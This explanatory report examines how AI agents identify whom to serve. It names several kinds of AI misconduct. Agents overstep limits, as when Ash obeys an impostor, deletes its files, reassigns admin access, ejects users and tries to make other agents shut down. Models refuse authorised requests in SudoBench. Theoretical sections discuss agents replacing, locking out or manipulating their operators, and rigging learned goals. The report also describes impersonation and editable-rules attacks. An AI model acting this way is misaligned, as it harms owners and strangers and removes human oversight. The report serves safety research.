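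Shapira and colleagues present case studies and didn't try to estimate how often each failure happens, because one counterexample is enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the team didn't document every failed attempt, so a rate can't be calculated from the published cases. The agents were also more exposed than usual. In the revised web version, the team acknowledges that OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent, and that the agents in the study had unrestricted command of their machines, contrary to the default settings.

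Some of the failures involved no impersonation. In case 2, a researcher who owned neither Doug nor Mira asked them to list, create and transfer files, and they did most of what she asked, refusing only what looked overtly suspicious. Another researcher told Ash that time was short and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages that did not concern him. A better login would not have prevented these failures. The agents needed a rule about what strangers may ask for, and they applied whatever rule they had inconsistently. When one researcher asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model and had the same owner.

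Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a coherent picture of whom they serve, and by default satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively. This amounts to serving whoever currently occupies the role, while letting anyone take it over by being insistent.

Case 7 showed that the owner did have special standing when he spoke up. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained in a public channel. He rejected each remedy as inadequate, and Ash went from offering to redact his name to deleting names from its memory to agreeing to leave the server. Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour when its owner, Chris, told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted Ash gone. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay."

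Ash put the owner's word above the stranger's as soon as Chris arrived. Until then, Ash had treated its own removal as something a stranger could decide, and Chris's message did nothing about the names Ash had already deleted. The case also shows how much an impostor could gain by passing for Chris.

### A false name

In case 8, a researcher whose requests Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed, because a Discord account's user ID stays the same when its display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no history there, so it judged by the name and tone and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

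The researcher's user ID was the same in both channels. In the first, Ash only had to notice from the conversation that "Chris" was the person it had just refused. In the second, it had to know whether this was the real Chris, which would have required a record of Chris's own ID. New instructions in Ash's files then supported the false claim, so an agent that checked them to find out whom to obey would have concluded that it should obey the impostor. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same method to make Ash send an alarming accusation to all its email contacts.

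In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent leaked all the target data in 40 of 40 cases when an email's sender matched a named colleague in its workspace, and in 19 of 40 when role titles replaced the names. The paper attributes the drop to identity verification, but matching a name is weak verification, as Ash's experience shows. The titles made it harder for the agent to connect the sender with somebody it knew. They didn't settle whose instructions it should have followed, so the result isn't an argument for role-based designation.

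Sometimes a model helps create the evidence that an impostor relies on. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026), a user claimed to be the developer of each of five models. All five rejected the unsupported claim. The user then asked each model to devise a test that would settle it. Claude refused because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a test, graded it and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information.

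This had little effect on what the user could do. When asked, Qwen and Mistral answered that the new status brought no extra permissions, and Llama kept refusing requests for secrets such as keys and server names. The user now seemed to be a developer but still had no developer's credentials. Fooling Ash was more dangerous because the model that judged the claim also controlled the machine, with no separate check in between.

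### A rules document with an outside editor

In case 10, an outsider controlled a document that the agent Ash treated as its rules. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in special ways. Following these rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

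Shapira and colleagues first reported only that Ash complied. They corrected this in their revised web version, reporting that Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal, the researcher reworded the text, sometimes guided by Ash's objections, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

Nobody pretended to be Chris here. Ash seems to have trusted the rules because of where it found them, since text in an agent's memory usually comes from its owner or its own earlier work. Ash was in effect following whoever could edit the linked page. Checking the link's address would not have exposed this, because the address stayed the same however often the outsider changed the rules.

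*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes a later experiment on a similar weakness, which tested twelve attack scenarios on a live OpenClaw agent using four models in turn. The attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average when the agent's stored state was intact. After the experimenters tampered with its stored capabilities, identity or knowledge alone, the average rose to between 64% and 74%. Even the most robust model became more than three times as vulnerable.

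### How often models obey the wrong person

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, turned incidents from *Agents of Chaos* into eight attack scenarios and tried them on fifteen models. The fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused only half, so a higher price did not mean more caution. Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models precisely, but the spread is wide enough to show that the choice of model matters a great deal.

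*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that also catches models that are too suspicious. It has 135 pairs of scenarios. The user's request is the same in both scenarios of a pair, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse in the other, because the user's permissions or a document's author differ. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always obeys or always refuses scores zero.

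The experimenters ran ten models in April and May 2026. Without information about authority, the two versions look identical to the model, so it can pass only by chance. The pass rate was 5.8%, and in 55% of pairs the models carried out both requests. The experimenters then added a list of permissions and a label that named each document's author and showed whether the software had verified them. The pass rate rose to 49%. The models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%, but they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised ones. Some of these failures came from a limit on the number of turns. In others, the model refused because the data was sensitive, even though the person asking was entitled to it.

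The test did not cover impersonation. It assumes that the software has already identified the user correctly, so the figures show what can go wrong for Ana and Ben even with a perfect login. A model with accurate information may still obey someone who lacks permission, and it fails authorised users more than a third of the time. A software check that blocked every unauthorised action would raise the pass rate only to 63%, because it can't make a model do what it has declined to do.

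Siu and colleagues also tested something close to a false display name. They put a forged author label or a forged permission inside a document, and the ten models acted on it in 25 of 300 runs, though six of them never did. The models did much better than Ash, but they had genuine labels to compare with the forgeries and instructions to ignore any label inside a document.

### What a permanent user ID fixes

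After case 8, Shapira and colleagues suggested storing the owner's permanent Discord ID alongside the display name in the agent's instructions, so that the agent could check the sender in any channel. They call this a partial remedy, specific to one platform and harder to apply when an agent works across services that may have no stable IDs.

The remedy should stop someone using a false name if the model receives the sender's ID. Siu and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw and three related systems and found that none passes a stable user ID to the model. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but it uses the result only to restrict certain tools. Its security policy assumes one trusted operator, and the project closed a report about this behaviour as "not planned". However, Ash had access to Discord IDs in February, so whether the model receives an ID may depend on the version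 or the chat service.

The ID also needs to be stored where the agent cannot change it. Otherwise, an impostor who gets past the check once can have the agent replace it. Ordinary software could compare the sender's ID with the stored one before a message reaches the model.

Even then, the ID identifies an account rather than a person. Like the user name "ana", it works as a description of whoever controls the account.

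An agent that identifies Ana by a stored Discord ID will obey Ben if he steals her account, but turn him away if the company properly appoints him to replace her and he writes from his own. The company could give him Ana's account, but then the agent couldn't tell her old orders from his new ones. Replacing the stored ID is a sensible alternative, but someone must have the authority to do it. If only the old account can approve the change, Ana or a thief who has taken her account can block her successor by refusing.

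In Case 15, which comes close to this situation, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warned that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents relied on Andy's Discord ID, so they asked for confirmation on Discord. Andy answered, "I am still me, your creator", and they treated the matter as settled.

The two agents reached the right conclusion, because the email was fake. But a thief in control of the Discord account would have given the same answer. The researcher then offered other proof, including a photograph, and Doug objected that the sender controlled these methods too. Shapira and colleagues think this reasoning is sound, but point out that it leaves an owner who really has lost his account no way to regain the agent's trust. The agents also became more confident because they agreed with each other, although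 both were relying on the same account.

Kodathala proposes a stronger check. Each user has a secret key, which their software uses to sign every message. The signature covers the content, the time and a number that works only once. A gateway on a separate machine verifies the signature and decides whether the user may have the agent take the requested action. The agent cannot read or change the gateway's policy. Someone who calls himself Chris cannot produce Chris's signature, and replaying one of Chris's old messages fails because its number has already been used. With the gateway in place, none of the eight attacks succeeded against any of the fifteen models.

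This improves on a stored ID because an impostor can no longer succeed just by seeming to be the owner. But Kodathala's design assumes that nobody discloses the keys. If Ben has Ana's key, he can sign as Ana, and the gateway will let him do whatever its policy allows her to do. The policy can still limit the damage, for example by restricting which recipients the agent may write to.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

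In August 2025, intruders used an AI agent's authority without giving the agent any instructions. Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to deal with potential customers. To do this, it held OAuth tokens, the delegated permissions described earlier, for those businesses' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

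According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June and stole the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the incident, that from 8 August to at least 18 August the intruders exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys that might open other systems. On 9 August the intruders also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

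Larsen and colleagues point out that the theft did not depend on any flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce received valid tokens and returned the data they covered. The intruders did not need to deceive the chatbot, since they could present its tokens themselves. No model was involved in the decision to return the data, so a model that never mistook a stranger for its owner would have made no difference.

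On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, on the understanding that the permissions belonged to the customers and the intruders had no right to them. Under a rule of serving whoever holds the token, Salesforce would have been right to serve the intruders. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft, in its 20 August alert, asked customers to re-authenticate the connection between Drift and Salesforce but did not mention that tokens had been stolen.

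Revoking the tokens cut off the rightful users along with the thieves, because the same tokens worked for both. The customers could recover because they had their own Salesforce accounts and could approve a new connection from there. If the warning to Doug and Mira had been true, Andy would have had no similar way to recover, since the only proof they accepted was the account he had lost.

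## When the AI can choose who fills the role

The intruders who stole Drift's tokens took over an agent's authority from outside, but an agent can also change who directs it. Ash reassigned administrative access because it mistook an impostor for its owner. An agent that plans further ahead might knowingly make the same change because its goal would be easier to achieve with somebody else in charge.

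### The arithmetic of replacing Ana

Suppose Ana's agent can either leave her in the role or edit the account settings to install Ben. If she stays, Ana rates everything that follows at 6. If the agent installs Ben, he rates what follows at 10, because he wants little and the agent can easily supply it. Ana rates that same future at −20, since she has lost control of the accounts and Ben has moved the reserve. (The numbers are invented.)

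Let V(x, a) be the value of everything that follows action a, judged by the wishes of person x. This is the total of v(x, t), from the comparison of the five rules, over all future times. Let "now" be whoever holds the role when the agent decides, and next(a) whoever holds it after action a. For simplicity, assume that a change of occupant takes effect at once and lasts.

| Rule | Score of action a | Keep Ana | Install Ben |
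|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant at each time | V(next(a), a) | V(Ana, keep) = 6 | V(Ben, install) = 10 |
| Current occupant | V(now, a) | V(Ana, keep) = 6 | V(Ana, install) = −20 |
| Fixed person | V(Ana, a) | V(Ana, keep) = 6 | V(Ana, install) = −20 |

If the agent serves whoever occupies the role at each time, it installs Ben, because 10 is greater than 6. Under the other two rules, it keeps Ana, because 6 is greater than −20. A succession rule gives the same result as those two if Ana's wishes govern the decision to hand over the role. Otherwise, the agent compares 10 with 6 again whenever it can get Ben validly appointed.

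Comparing Ben's 10 with Ana's 6 means putting their satisfaction on one scale. If the engineers had measured Ben's in units twice as large, his 10 would be a 5 and the agent would keep Ana. So anyone who builds an agent on this rule has to decide how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, and that decision affects who is in charge. The other two rules don't need this comparison, because both numbers they use are Ana's.

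Security helps only while it keeps the agent's chance of success low enough. Suppose an attempt to install Ben succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt gets the agent shut down, which counts as 0 for everybody. Not trying is worth 6. Under the rule of serving the occupant at each time, the attempt is worth 10p, so the agent will try once p exceeds 60%. Better security lowers p, but a more capable agent raises it. Under the current-occupant rule, the attempt is worth −20p, which is always less than 6.

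Ben is also only one candidate. An agent could search for the person who is easiest to satisfy, or engineer a successor of its own, such as a shell company whose charter asks for nothing but a monthly balance, or a program that answers every report with "approved". It's doubtful that such a program has wishes at all, but a rule that infers wishes from the messages in a channel would not notice. The wider the search, the higher the best score for replacing Ana can go, while the score for keeping her stays at 6. (The agent might also leave Ana in place and change what she wants, which is a problem for rules fixed on her too.)

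The current-occupant rule and the fixed-person rule differ once Ben is in the role. Suppose the agent installs him by accident and can then reverse the change. Reversing it is worth 4 by Ana's wishes and −5 by Ben's, while leaving him there is still worth −20 by hers and 10 by his. An agent fixed on Ana puts her back. The current-occupant rule removes the motive for replacing an operator, but it gives the agent no reason to undo a replacement, because the agent now judges by Ben's wishes and so leaves him in the role.

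### The robot operator

An agent may have reasons to replace its operator even if the replacement is no easier to please. Stuart Armstrong (2017) describes several in *Corrigibility thoughts II*, a blog post about corrigible agents, which are agents disposed to let their principal correct, change or shut them down. He points out that designers typically define a correction as a narrow physical or digital event, such as the press of a button or a charge in a wire. The definition doesn't mention the human who is supposed to press the button, so an AI could keep the button working and replace the human with a robot or a second wire.

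An AI with this definition is at best indifferent between a human and a robot that does exactly the same thing. Armstrong grants that some considerations would discourage replacing the human. The swap may be expensive, the operator may know things the AI wants to learn, and the AI may have some rough motive against harming people. But other considerations favour the swap. A robot might extract what the operator knows from her brain faster than she would reveal it through her behaviour. And an AI that sincerely wants to preserve its correction mechanism may replace her with something that doesn't die.

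This last motive complicates attempts to solve the problem by making the AI care about its safety equipment. In the discussion that followed, someone suggested motivating the AI to maintain its shutdown circuitry. The reply was that such an AI would have a reason to kill the human, who might tamper with the circuit, and that protecting the circuit does not protect its human component unless the designer has defined that component.

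Armstrong saw three possible solutions. Designers could define the operator properly, which he called "a very tricky challenge", or secure the operator physically and cognitively, or hope that the AI learns early not to harm her.

### Defining the operator by the input channel

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the designer didn't need a proper definition of the operator. The commenter compared the problem to making a boat travel with the wind, which can be done with sensors and a motor, or with a sail, which doesn't need to measure the wind. The designer could likewise define the operator implicitly as "that thing which has control over the input channel", and build the AI so that whoever has this control can easily direct it.

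Armstrong objected that anything able to control the operator would then become the operator, which didn't seem safe. The commenter agreed that this would follow but wasn't worried by it. If Ana has physical control of the AI, anyone who controls her can have the whole AI replaced anyway, so an AI that defers to them adds little risk. To the commenter, such an AI also seemed much better than one that resists its operator's corrections for her own good. And Ana would presumably protect herself as carefully as she protects her AI.

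This answer assumes something about power that is true of a server in Ana's office but may not be true of an agent with copies on machines she can't reach. An agent like that could still do some good if it refused to obey Ana's kidnapper.

Armstrong then asked whether an AI that worked out how to control its controller wouldn't already be in control once it had a reasonable plan. The commenter agreed that an AI that has replaced its operator is a fixed point, meaning that once it is in charge it has no reason to change anything. But the commenter replied that the same is true of an AI that has rewritten its goals, and that doesn't show that AIs will inevitably rewrite their goals. An AI that does what its operator wants, where the operator is whatever currently has physical control of it, won't try to replace the operator, because the operator doesn't want that.

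Armstrong disagreed, arguing that once the AI can subvert the controller, it in effect has physical control of itself and so becomes the formal operator. The human's wishes then no longer count, and the AI may be willing to replace her, depending on how it is motivated. Its goal is still the same, but because control has changed, the word "operator" in that goal now refers to the AI.

Another objection in the discussion was that far more than one person influences the input channel. What Ana types depends on her husband, on the director of the film she saw last night, and even on the dolphin in that film. The operator would then be more or less the whole world, and it is hard to say, even informally, what following the whole world's wishes would mean.

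### Having control and being able to take it

The two sides mean different things by "control". In their last replies, the commenter takes the operator to be whatever is currently directing the AI, while Armstrong takes it to be whatever could direct the AI if it chose to.

On the first meaning, his objection does not refute the current-occupant rule. Ana still directs the agent while it is considering the plan to install Ben or itself, so it scores the plan by her wishes and gets −20, however workable the plan is.

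The rule fails under the second meaning. Once the agent can seize the channel, it is its own operator, so its goal of doing what the operator wants becomes the goal of doing what it wants itself. Since all it wants is to do what the operator wants, the goal is circular and every action fits it equally well. The agent's behavior then depends on habits and leftover preferences that nobody chose for this purpose. Armstrong's phrase about how the AI is motivated allows for roughly this outcome.

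There is a good reason to reject the second meaning even if the AI is not ambitious. It would count many people who have never sent the agent a message as its operators. If Ben has seen Ana's password on a sticky note, he could direct the agent, and so could the bank's administrator or a skilled burglar. But if the agent acquires its goal in training, designers cannot simply stipulate the first meaning, because obedience to a single operator fits both meanings equally well.

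Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a closely related argument to the commenter's in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He describes an "act-based" agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be corrigible. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to, so it doesn't need carefully balanced incentives. Christiano adds that predicting these preferences doesn't take a very accurate model of a person. An agent can be quite confused about Ana and still predict that she would object to being lied to.

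That argument is persuasive about what Ana wants, but it works only if the agent has already identified its overseer. Ana would surely object to being replaced, and a more intelligent agent would predict this more easily. But if the word "operator" in the agent's goal no longer refers to her, the agent can predict her objection perfectly and still ignore it.

### A prophecy that fulfils itself

Another Christiano essay, *Approval directed agents*, describes a design close to the current-occupant rule. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur can change its own overseer, but only if Hugh would rate that action highly.

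In one version Arthur learns what Hugh approves of from ratings that Hugh may enter after the event. Christiano expects Arthur to make no effort to manipulate the ratings, but acknowledges that its predictions depend on what it expects itself to do. This can undermine the rule. Suppose Ana would rate keeping her at 0.8 and installing Ben at 0.1, while Ben would rate them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the agent thinks there is a probability q that Ben will be the one entering the ratings, it expects these scores:

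- keeping Ana: 0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.8 − 0.6q
- installing Ben: 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q

The scores are equal when q is one half. An agent that expects to keep Ana has a low q and keeps her, while one that expects to install Ben has a high q and installs him. Either expectation comes true, and the arithmetic does not favour either outcome. This is still better than the rule of serving the occupant at each time, under which the agent would compare Ana's 0.8 with Ben's 0.9 and always install Ben.

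Designers can remove the loop by fixing the date of the judgement. The agent would score each option by the rating Ana would give it before the agent acts, or by the rating that would have been entered if the agent had not acted. The current-occupant rule is therefore safe only if the agent follows the wishes of the person who holds the role when it decides, no matter who records those wishes later.

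A dated version also gives the agent a reason to stop the next substitution. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ben will steal the role next month. Judged by Ana's wishes, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−20) = 3.4. If locking the account against any change of occupant prevents the theft but lowers the value to her by 1, it is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so the agent locks the account. This is welcome against a thief, but if the company is about to replace Ana properly and she objects, the agent would lock out her successor by the same reasoning. The agent may even have reason to rewrite its own rule as "serve Ana", since that rule would serve her wishes better.

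So a rule meant to follow the role can turn into rigid designation if the current occupant wants it to. Christiano accepts something similar for Arthur, which stays approval-directed only as long as Hugh approves of that. A company therefore can't rely on the current-occupant rule for the orderly succession that made a role attractive.

### What a definition of control must exclude

Defining the operator as whoever controls the input channel works only if the definition excludes several things that would ordinarily count as control. It must exclude the mere ability to take over the channel, for the reasons already given. It must also exclude future control, because otherwise the agent could benefit by arranging who will have it.

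The AI must be ineligible for the role, along with anyone or anything it has built, hired or instructed to send messages. Otherwise Armstrong's robot operator would qualify, and so would a script that types "approved" into Ana's account. Requiring a human would not be enough, because the AI could pay one.

Influence that passes through the agent's own actions is harder to exclude. The agent could persuade Ana to resign and recommend Ben. Ben would then be a human whom the company has appointed and who currently directs the agent, but he would have the role because the agent preferred him. An agent that helps with personnel matters will also affect appointments in innocent ways, for example by reporting Ana's sales figures accurately. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following the instructions of a human overseer "without inappropriately influencing them".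 A definition of whom the agent should serve must similarly rule out inappropriate influence on the choice of overseer, and most of the difficulty is in deciding which influence is inappropriate. In a comment on *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018), Christiano agreed that if a useful concept of corrigibility exists, nobody has defined it precisely yet.

Ordinary background influence, like that of the husband and the film director, seems easier to handle. The definition could count only the last person who deliberately sends the agent an instruction. That would rule out the dolphin, but it would also treat Ana as the operator when someone is standing behind her with a gun.

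Each exclusion also makes the proposal less appealing, because part of its original appeal was that the agent didn't need to know where its instructions came from. Now the agent has to check whether the person at the keyboard is human, is acting deliberately and got there without its help. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) instead proposes models whose only objective is to empower their "designated human principal" to guide and correct them. Controlling the channel would not by itself make anyone the principal of such a model. Someone still has to designate the principal and say whether that designation can change.

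### Rigging and influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats a related problem mathematically, in a way that helps to sort these cases. It studies agents that learn what their goal is while already pursuing it. Each possible goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process specifies how probable each reward function is, given the history. Because the history includes the agent's own actions, the agent may be able to affect which goal it learns.

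In the running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and so asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour cannot change, on average, the reward function it will learn. Let E(R | h) be the average reward function that the process assigns after a complete history h. At any point in the agent's life, the sum

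Σ P(h | policy) × E(R | h), taken over all complete histories h,

must come out the same for every policy, that is, for every way the agent might behave from then on. The child's process fails this test, because the sum is "banker" if the child plans to ask the mother and "doctor" if the child plans to ask the father.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent only discovers a goal that the world has already settled. Formally, there must be a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

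P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), taken over all environments μ.

Here, the agent's actions serve only as evidence about which environment it is in. If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know what they will agree on, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact settles the child's career before the child asks. Such a fact would have to make "banker" certain, to match the mother's answer, and also make "doctor" certain, to match the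 father's. A partial converse also holds. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average results by allowing a large enough set of possible environments.

### The principal as something to learn

These definitions apply to the choice of principal if we treat "Ana's wishes" and "Ben's wishes" as the two reward functions. Suppose the agent serves whoever holds the role at each time, and assume for simplicity that a change takes effect at once and lasts. The agent then learns "Ben's wishes" if it installs Ben and "Ana's wishes" if it doesn't. This rule is riggable in the same way as the child's choice of parent, with 10 and 6 in place of 10 and 1.

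Riggable processes have worse effects than favouritism. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is worse for both careers. They prove that relabelling the goals of any riggable process can produce this kind of waste, where the agent does something certain to be worse by every goal it might learn. In the same way, Ana's agent might spend the company's money to install Ben, although Ana and Ben would both rather it kept the money.

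The paper also reports experiments in a small grid world, where the agent walks to a parent to ask, then to a pile of money or a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 with each step. A second agent treats whatever the mother would say as the right career, whether or not it asks her. When both agents know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the second agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The first agent walks to the mother to ask, although it already knows her answer, and scores 9.5.

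When both parents are certain to say "doctor", the first agent refuses to ask. Without an answer it still counts as undecided, so it takes the money and calculates its expected score as 4.9, though its score under the correct goal is −0.1. An agent that is learning whom to serve could do the same. If it suspects that its easy new operator is a thief and could find out by calling Ana, it has a reason not to call.

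An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins, without changing which side it plays. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

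A company could give the agent the same opportunity by tossing a coin to choose the operator. Suppose Ana wants the reserve in the old bank and Ben wants it in the new one. Heads makes Ana the operator and moves the reserve to the new bank, while tails makes Ben the operator and leaves it in the old bank. If the agent can swap the names before the toss, each still has an even chance of the job, but whoever gets it will already have the reserve where they want it, and the agent will have nothing to do. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had changed anyone's chances of getting the job would find nothing wrong.

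An agent can use Armstrong's robot operator to exploit the same gap. His 2017 post mentions an agent that is "unbiased" but not uninfluenceable, which would want a robot whose verdicts have the same average as the human's but a different spread. For example, an agent that must compromise between Ana and Ben can fully please neither. If a robot tossed a coin and named one of them, the average would stay the same, and the agent could pursue that person's wishes without compromise.

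### Which rules pass

The fixed-person rule is uninfluenceable because it gives "Ana" in every environment. A rule that serves whoever was operator at a stated time is also uninfluenceable if that time came before the agent's first action. Otherwise, the agent could rig it.

The current-occupant rule does not fit the framework neatly. The paper's agents maximise the reward function they will eventually have learned, while an agent under this rule tries to fulfil the wishes of whoever holds the role when it decides. Calling the rule riggable would be accurate in that the agent can influence whom it will serve next week, but it would mislead readers about the agent's incentives, because the agent gains nothing if that later person is easy to please.

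A succession rule is the hardest to make safe, because people must be able to hand over the role while the agent is running. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that humans can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". To make the process uninfluenceable, its designers must rigorously define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "parent". For Ana's company, they would also need to define "appointing" and "resigning".

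They do offer a general repair, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, but one told to maximise whatever will be written there in an hour can write something itself. The repair is to make its goal what *would* have been written there if nobody had turned it on. The agent then cannot influence its goal, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

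Putting the principal's name in the envelope creates a succession rule that the agent can't exploit, because the agent serves whoever would have held the role if the agent had never been switched on. If Ana hands the role to Ben for family reasons, she would have done so anyway, so the agent then serves Ben. If the agent engineers the handover, it continues to serve Ana.

The repair has limits. In the imagined company without the agent, Ana may have resigned in March from overwork, so the longer the agent runs, the less reliably the imagined occupant matches the real one. The company also could not remove Ana for misusing the agent, because without the agent there would have been no misuse. And uninfluenceability protects the choice of principal only from the agent, so if Ben would have stolen the password anyway, the rule designates Ben.

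The paper also describes an algebraic repair that makes any riggable process unriggable by adding corrections to the reward functions, but this can have strange results. Suppose that Ana keeps the role by default, but the agent may call a vote that she and Ben are equally likely to win. With the repair, if Ben wins, the agent gives each person's wishes a weight of 0.5. If Ana wins, it gives her wishes a weight of 1.5 and Ben's a weight of −0.5, so it works against Ben after he loses the vote. The average over the two outcomes is exactly Ana's wishes, as the definition requires.

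### Paying the agent not to care

Designers could instead let the agent influence the choice but cancel any reward it gains by doing so. *Double Corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2016) does this by adjusting the AI's reward whenever its goal changes. The adjustment adds the reward the AI expected under the old goal and subtracts the reward it expects under the new one. In Ana's case, installing Ben yields 10 + 6 − 10 = 6, the same as keeping her.

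The agent then has no reason to replace Ana, but no reason to keep her either, and her −20 does not enter the sum. If the edit brought the agent even a trivial gain, it would install Ben. Armstrong also found that the AI is not indifferent to its own forecasts, and gains by distorting them beforehand if it knows a change is coming. With forecasts of 9 under Ana and 2 under Ben, installing him would give the agent 10 + 9 − 2 = 17. Armstrong's remedy was a second compensating reward to cover changes in the forecasts, and he later marked the post as obsolete and replaced it. Christiano commented there that this sort of surgery on an AI's goals was at best "plan C". He expected more robustness from an AI that understands and satisfies people's short-term preferences, such as the preference that it follow direct instructions.

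A reader of the robot operator post suggested the simpler approach of telling the AI that its operator is the agent that created it. The AI has already been created when it first acts, so nothing it does afterwards can change who created it. Armstrong replied that "a physical event" seems much easier to define than "an operator" or "a subagent", the reader's term for what a creator makes.

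## Fixing the principal by the AI's causal history

Armstrong doubted that an AI's creator would be easy to define. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a definition. She calls her proposal Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. An AI built this way would consider many hypotheses about what kind of world it is in. Under each hypothesis, it would:

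1. find its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing;
2. check whether any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI;
3. discard the hypothesis if it finds one, because the hypothesis probably describes a simulation that somebody hostile is running;
4. otherwise, decide which precursors are human;
5. combine what those humans want into a goal.

The AI doesn't know which of the remaining hypotheses is true, so it also has to combine their goals. Kosoy suggests either putting the goals on one scale and adding them up, or letting each hypothesis vote on what the AI should do, with votes weighted by how probable the hypothesis was at the start.

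No computer could carry out these steps literally. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy 2023), an overview of her research programme, treats a later version as an informal specification of what the AI should aim for, which a practical algorithm might approximate.

### A world with the AI in it

An AI can look for its creators only if its picture of the world includes a time before it existed. In Filan's interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that ideal agents in the standard theory lack such a picture. They describe everything in terms of their own actions and inputs, so they can't describe events before their first input. Such an agent would also take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of physics, because "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is a simple hypothesis when stated in terms of pixels.

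Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the world from the outside. The AI knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical world for a place where that code is running. The AI should expect to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

The AI finds other programs in a similar way, by asking whether the world would be different if a program's output were different. Suppose a program checks whether a very large number is prime. If the opposite answer would have changed anything in the world, then something in the world is running the program.

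A critic objected that this test detects only whether the world contains information about a program's result. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, and another searches for a proof that there is none. Each result settles the other, so the test would find both programs even if only one were running. Kosoy answered that a world with a human in it contains all the human's responses along the way, which is far more information than a final yes or no.

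The AI then has to decide which programs are agents and what they want. It scores each possible goal U for a program H as follows:

score = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as H does) − K(U)

A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation, and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal. Suppose "keep the company solvent" takes 20 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2⁵⁰ would do as well at it as Ana. The score is 50 − 20 = 30, so this is a good account of what Ana wants. Realistic numbers would be much larger. Nothing does better than a table at the goal of being exactly that table, but describing that goal takes so many bits that the second term cancels the first.

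A reader of a summary of PreDCA objected that Ana makes so many choices over a lifetime that "do exactly what Ana's brain would do" could score higher than anything she would recognise as a goal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy uses a revised measure that typically rules out such goals. The measure compares Ana with policies that short programs can produce, so a goal that merely copies her behaviour scores almost nothing for its length.

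### Who could have prevented the AI

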